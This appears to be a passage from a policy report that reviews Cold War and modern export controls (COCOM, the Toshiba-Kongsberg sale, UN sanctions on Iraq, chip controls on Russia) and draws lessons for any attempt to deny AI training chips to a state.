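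Changes to COCOM's lists also needed unanimity, as a CIA paper noted. An item already on a list stayed there until every member agreed to remove it, but members could sell new technology freely until all of them agreed to add it. A similar rule for AI hardware would leave each new type of chip unrestricted until the last government consented.

At first, American aid kept Western Europe in the embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid. Under American law, countries that sold restricted goods could lose their aid, but no president ever imposed that penalty. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, partly because the Korean War had ended and partly because European members wanted to trade.

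Controls tightened again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports of the most restricted goods to the Soviet Union, according to the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

COCOM also had a forerunner of the compute threshold, a ceiling on the performance of computers that companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 its members raised the ceiling by 50%, to a "processing data rate" of 48. *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reports that the new ceiling allowed sales of some of IBM's 4300 machines but probably not Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782.

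Even American officials disagreed about what the number meant. The Defense Department treated it as a strict limit, but the Commerce Department called it an informal trigger for closer scrutiny, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. COCOM raised its ceiling as better computers became ordinary products. A limit on AI training would probably have to fall as algorithms improved, so regulators would have to lower it despite the same commercial pressure to raise it.

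### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules involved machine tools. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell a Soviet trading organisation four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes them as two storeys high and able to shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, which COCOM allowed, for civilian use. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronic controls.

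A former employee of the Japanese trading company involved reported the sale to COCOM in late 1985, after the Soviet Union had been using the machines for more than a year. No customs officer or inspector had uncovered it.

The damage from the sale is harder to establish than the breach itself. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concludes that the machines let the Soviet Union mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines much harder to track. But the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

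Western European companies also sold milling machines to the Soviet Union. Toshiba claimed that a French company may have sold similar machines first, according to Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. American government sources replied that the submarines became quiet only after the Japanese sales. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports. Norway and those four companies' home countries all belonged to COCOM.

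Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. The US Congress went further in 1988, passing a law that shut companies convicted of such sales out of the American market for two to five years. COCOM itself could not punish the company, so the main deterrent was the threat of losing American customers. The foreign direct product rule relies on a similar dependence on the United States today.

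The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) explains why four machines could matter so much. A few diverted units of most products are of little military use, because copying a product requires the skills and factories behind it. The exception is "keystone equipment", which makes other goods in quantity. A precision grinder or milling machine, for example, keeps producing parts for years after it arrives. Lithography machines are the equivalent for AI chips, so one diverted machine could damage an embargo more than a large shipment of finished chips.

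### The gap in Soviet computing

In 1987 the National Academies estimated that the Soviet Union was on average about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and did not appear to be catching up. In 1990 the United States was ahead in 15 of 20 military-related technologies, up from 13 in 1986. The Soviet Union lagged while COCOM's controls were in force, but it is much less clear that the controls caused the lag.

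Soviet agents obtained a great deal of restricted technology. Documents that a KGB officer passed to the West in 1981 indicate that the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980. Export controls applied to about 70% of the items it obtained. In 1983, Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler who reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point, tried to ship seven powerful VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

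The National Academies warn that the Soviet documents may exaggerate, because the officials who wrote them wanted to impress their superiors. Western intelligence officials also considered espionage a more valuable channel than diversion, and export controls do little to prevent espionage. Still, a lack of Western samples can hardly explain the whole lag.

The Soviet economy made poor use of the computers it had. Factories earned rewards for meeting production quotas and had little reason to service machines after delivery. At a farm research institute in Uzbekistan, an expensive computer built to a copied IBM design ran only three hours a day, against a norm of 15. It kept overheating because its room had no air conditioning.

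In *Soviet Advanced Technology*, Wolcott (1993) found similar problems in the development of high-performance computers. Researchers in Kiev designed a parallel machine called the ES-2701 and built the first prototype in 1984. The factory had little interest in producing a machine with an unproven design and a very small market. The ministry then decided to move production to another city, although the engineers had already written the manufacturing documents for the first factory. The project ended after three prototypes.

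Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, reviewed earlier research and found no substantial evidence that American controls significantly slowed Soviet technological progress. They note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and that Soviet technology lagged throughout. They attribute the lag mainly to dependence on foreign products, weak research institutions and the planned economy's inability to build on what it imported.

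The controls may still have slowed Soviet computing. If the lag stayed the same length while Western computing advanced quickly, Soviet computing was advancing quickly too, and nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced with free access to Western parts. Wolcott also notes that security controls on both sides forced the Soviet Union to develop all the supporting industries for its advanced computers separately. The controls probably made the weaknesses of Soviet industry more damaging, since its designers could not buy better components abroad.

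By the late 1980s, restricting computers at all had also become harder. The Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made in Taiwan and South Korea, which were not COCOM members. According to Tech Monitor, COCOM cut its list of controlled civilian technologies by a third in 1990 and halved what remained in 1991. COCOM dissolved in 1994.

### Iraq, where the veto protected the embargo

The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. All five permanent members voted for it. After Iraq's defeat, resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so.

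The UN embargo on Iraq, like the later sanctions on North Korea, had no end date, so the United States or Britain could veto any attempt to lift it. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. By the late 1990s, France, Russia and China wanted to relax the sanctions but could not end them. Any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could also put individual shipments on hold. By 2002 these holds, most of them American, covered contracts worth about $5 billion.

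This arrangement kept the embargo in force for almost 13 years, but it also weakened Iraq's reason to comply. President Clinton said in November 1997 that sanctions would remain "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam Hussein] lasts". A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does gains little by obeying. An AI agreement with open-ended penalties would need to give violators a credible way to end them, such as automatic relief after inspectors certify compliance.

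UN inspectors in Iraq supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents before they left in 1998. They returned in November 2002 and reported that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines for a missile that exceeded the permitted range. They oversaw the destruction of about 70 of those missiles before the American-led invasion in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq on behalf of the occupying powers, reported in 2004 that the country had no stockpiles of banned weapons. The group found only scattered old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that its ability to restart the programme then declined. Saddam had hoped to revive some of this work once sanctions ended.

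The embargo's effect is difficult to separate from that of the 1991 war and the inspections. The best evidence that the embargo worked comes from 1998 to 2002, when Iraq did not rebuild its stockpiles even though there were no inspectors in the country. But Iraq also feared an attack and wanted the sanctions lifted, so the shortage of imports may not have been the main reason. *Containing Iraq* (2004), by George Lopez and David Cortright, emphasises money, citing American estimates that Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s.

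Iraq recovered some of that money by smuggling oil. From December 1996 the UN let it sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods, and kept the proceeds in an account that Iraq did not control. A UN-appointed inquiry led by Paul Volcker found in 2005 that Iraq had earned about $11 billion from oil it sold outside this programme, and another $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges from companies inside it.

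Jordan, Turkey and Syria bought much of the smuggled oil. The United States knowingly tolerated the sales to Jordan and Turkey because both were its partners and had lost a great deal of trade to the embargo. The reverse veto could keep the sanctions legally binding, but it could not make neighbouring states apply them.

The embargo also severely harmed Iraqi civilians, although one widely quoted estimate of the harm was probably wrong. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government implied that about 500,000 more children under five had died between 1991 and 1998 than would have if earlier trends had continued. Later surveys found no comparable rise in child mortality. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 results.

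Even without that figure, the evidence of malnutrition, poverty and damaged water systems is strong, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq resigned in protest. An embargo limited to AI chips would not block food or medicine. It would also leave the target's other income untouched, so the target could spend more than Iraq could on smuggling and on its own factories.

### Russia after 2022

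In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, and it could have blocked UN sanctions the same way. The United States and its allies instead used their own laws to restrict sales of chips and many other goods to Russia, and the coalition grew to 39 countries. The United States also extended its foreign direct product rule to cover a wide range of foreign-made products bound for Russia.

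No single government could block the whole coalition's sanctions on Russia, but any EU member could end the EU's part of them by refusing to renew it. The EU's economic sanctions had to be renewed every six months by unanimous agreement of its 27 governments, and Hungary delayed a renewal in January 2025 before giving way. Iraq's supporters on the Security Council had no similar power to end the UN embargo on Iraq.

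Studies of trade data agree that Russia went on importing large quantities of restricted goods, at higher prices.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (2025) | Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and 9% for other buyers |
| Nathaniel Sher, for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) | China's share of Russia's imports of "high-priority" goods, those most useful for weapons, rose from 32% in 2021 to 89% in 2023 |
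| Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) and the Yermak-McFaul sanctions group (January 2024) | Imports of goods found on the battlefield were worth $8.77 billion from January to October 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions |

The quantity of goods fell by more than their value. If the price of everything in the KSE figure had risen by 87%, Russia would have received about half of the pre-sanctions quantity, rather than 90%. This is a rough illustration, because the Finnish estimate covers only Chinese exports and continues into 2024. The Chinese goods may also have been different products or of lower quality.

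Russia's chip imports recovered quickly. According to KSE, imports of semiconductors and related technology rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022, though some of the increase may reflect higher prices and stockpiling. Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, examined Russian customs records for larger shipments of American chips between the invasion and the end of 2022 and found that about 75% of the shipments came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

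Turkey and Central Asia played a smaller part. The Financial Times reported that Turkey exported $158 million of high-priority goods to Russia and five former Soviet republics in the first nine months of 2023, compared with an average of $28 million for the same months from 2015 to 2021. Kazakhstan's sales of advanced chips to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg. Even the 2022 sales were a negligible part of Russia's supply.

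The United States made this trade riskier in December 2023, when it threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks have much more to lose than small trading companies in Hong Kong, which can close and reopen under another name. Chinese exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to around $300 million a month in early 2024, according to Sher. Exports were unusually high that December, so the comparison exaggerates the drop.

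### What investigators found in recovered weapons

For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. At least 80 of these types were already subject to American export controls. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) later collected data on about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons and traced 95% to companies based in the coalition of countries imposing export controls on Russia.

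Many of these components are ordinary chips also used in cars and household appliances. Russia had bought some before the invasion, so finding them in a missile does not prove that it evaded the embargo. Date codes provide better evidence. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, found that one Kh-101 cruise missile Russia fired at Kyiv in November 2022 was assembled no earlier than October, more than seven months after the new controls began.

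The group also examined a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. It contained more than 290 foreign electronic components. About three-quarters of them were linked to American companies, and many had production dates from 2021 to 2023. North Korea had been under UN sanctions for more than 15 years by then.

Production figures measure capacity more directly. The Financial Times, citing RUSI, reported in 2024 that Russian output of Kh-101 missiles had risen from 56 in 2021 to 420 in 2023. The controls did not prevent this increase, though output might have risen faster without them. Russia could send the chips it obtained to weapons factories and let civilian industry bear most of the shortage.

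### Missile chips and training chips

The chips in a missile are much easier to smuggle than those in a large training cluster, so the Russian evidence does not settle whether denying AI chips would work. The table compares the chips for 1,000 missiles with those for 180-day training runs on H100s. It assumes that each missile needs 100 foreign chips at an average of $50 each. H100s usually come in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kg each.

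| | 1,000 missiles | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Price of the chips | $5 million | $54 million | $5.4 billion |
| Weight | A few hundred kilograms | 26 tonnes, with servers | 2,600 tonnes, with servers |
| Power while in use | Negligible | 1.6 MW | 160 MW |

The missile figures are invented, but the difference in scale would remain even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. A van could carry the chips for 1,000 missiles. An 87% price rise would add about $4,000 to the cost of each missile, far too little to matter to a government at war, but it would add $4.7 billion to the cost of the chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

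Training chips also have to work together, whereas a bad missile component spoils one missile at most. A large training run requires fast networking equipment, compatible software and enough spare parts to replace chips that fail. Dozens of smugglers could supply missile factories independently, but if they were smuggling AI chips, someone would have to bring the chips together before the run could start.

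Experience with supercomputers supports this distinction. In 1987 the National Academies thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive goods that existed in small numbers, and gave supercomputers as their example. Wolcott adds that supercomputers needed a lot of on-site support, while workstations sold in quantities of 100,000 or more and were small enough to move easily. By then, some workstations could match the supercomputers of a decade earlier.

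AI chips meet only half of the National Academies' condition. They are expensive but not rare, since designers have shipped about 20 million. Buyers also need less help from the chips' makers than supercomputer buyers did, because ordinary server companies sell the chips in standard units. A restriction would therefore have to rely on the size of the training run rather than the rarity of individual chips.

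A low training limit removes most of this advantage, since the servers holding the 1,600 chips needed for a 10^25 FLOP run would fit in about one lorry.

Russia has reportedly obtained more than that. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August for about $300 million. Servers of this type are designed to hold eight leading AI chips, and the price per server, around $270,000, was about the release price of eight H100s alone. If every server was full, Russia received almost 8,900 chips in five months. If those chips matched the H100, together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days but would need nearly nine years for 10^27.

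AI chips are also harder to deny to a state than the chips in weapons. A missile destroys its chips, so Russia needs new chips for each missile, and a better embargo would soon reduce its output. A state keeps its AI chips for years, so an embargo on them takes much longer to work.

Stopping most of the chips also does less to prevent AI training than to limit missile production. If coalition members stopped 90% of the chips for Russia's missiles, Russia could build only a tenth as many. If they stopped 90% of the chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the state could still complete the run in about five years instead of 180 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would also take about five years on the remaining 160 chips, but the state could replace the missing 1,440 much more easily.

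The Soviet case may also make denial look more effective than it would be against China. Soviet factories had trouble using the Western technology that Soviet agents brought home, so the lag persisted even when the embargo leaked. Levin and colleagues see some of the same organisational problems in China but judge its companies and government agencies generally better at absorbing foreign technology. Chinese AI companies also compete for customers, which gives them a reason to use smuggled or rented chips well. Leaks could therefore help these companies much more than they helped Soviet computing.
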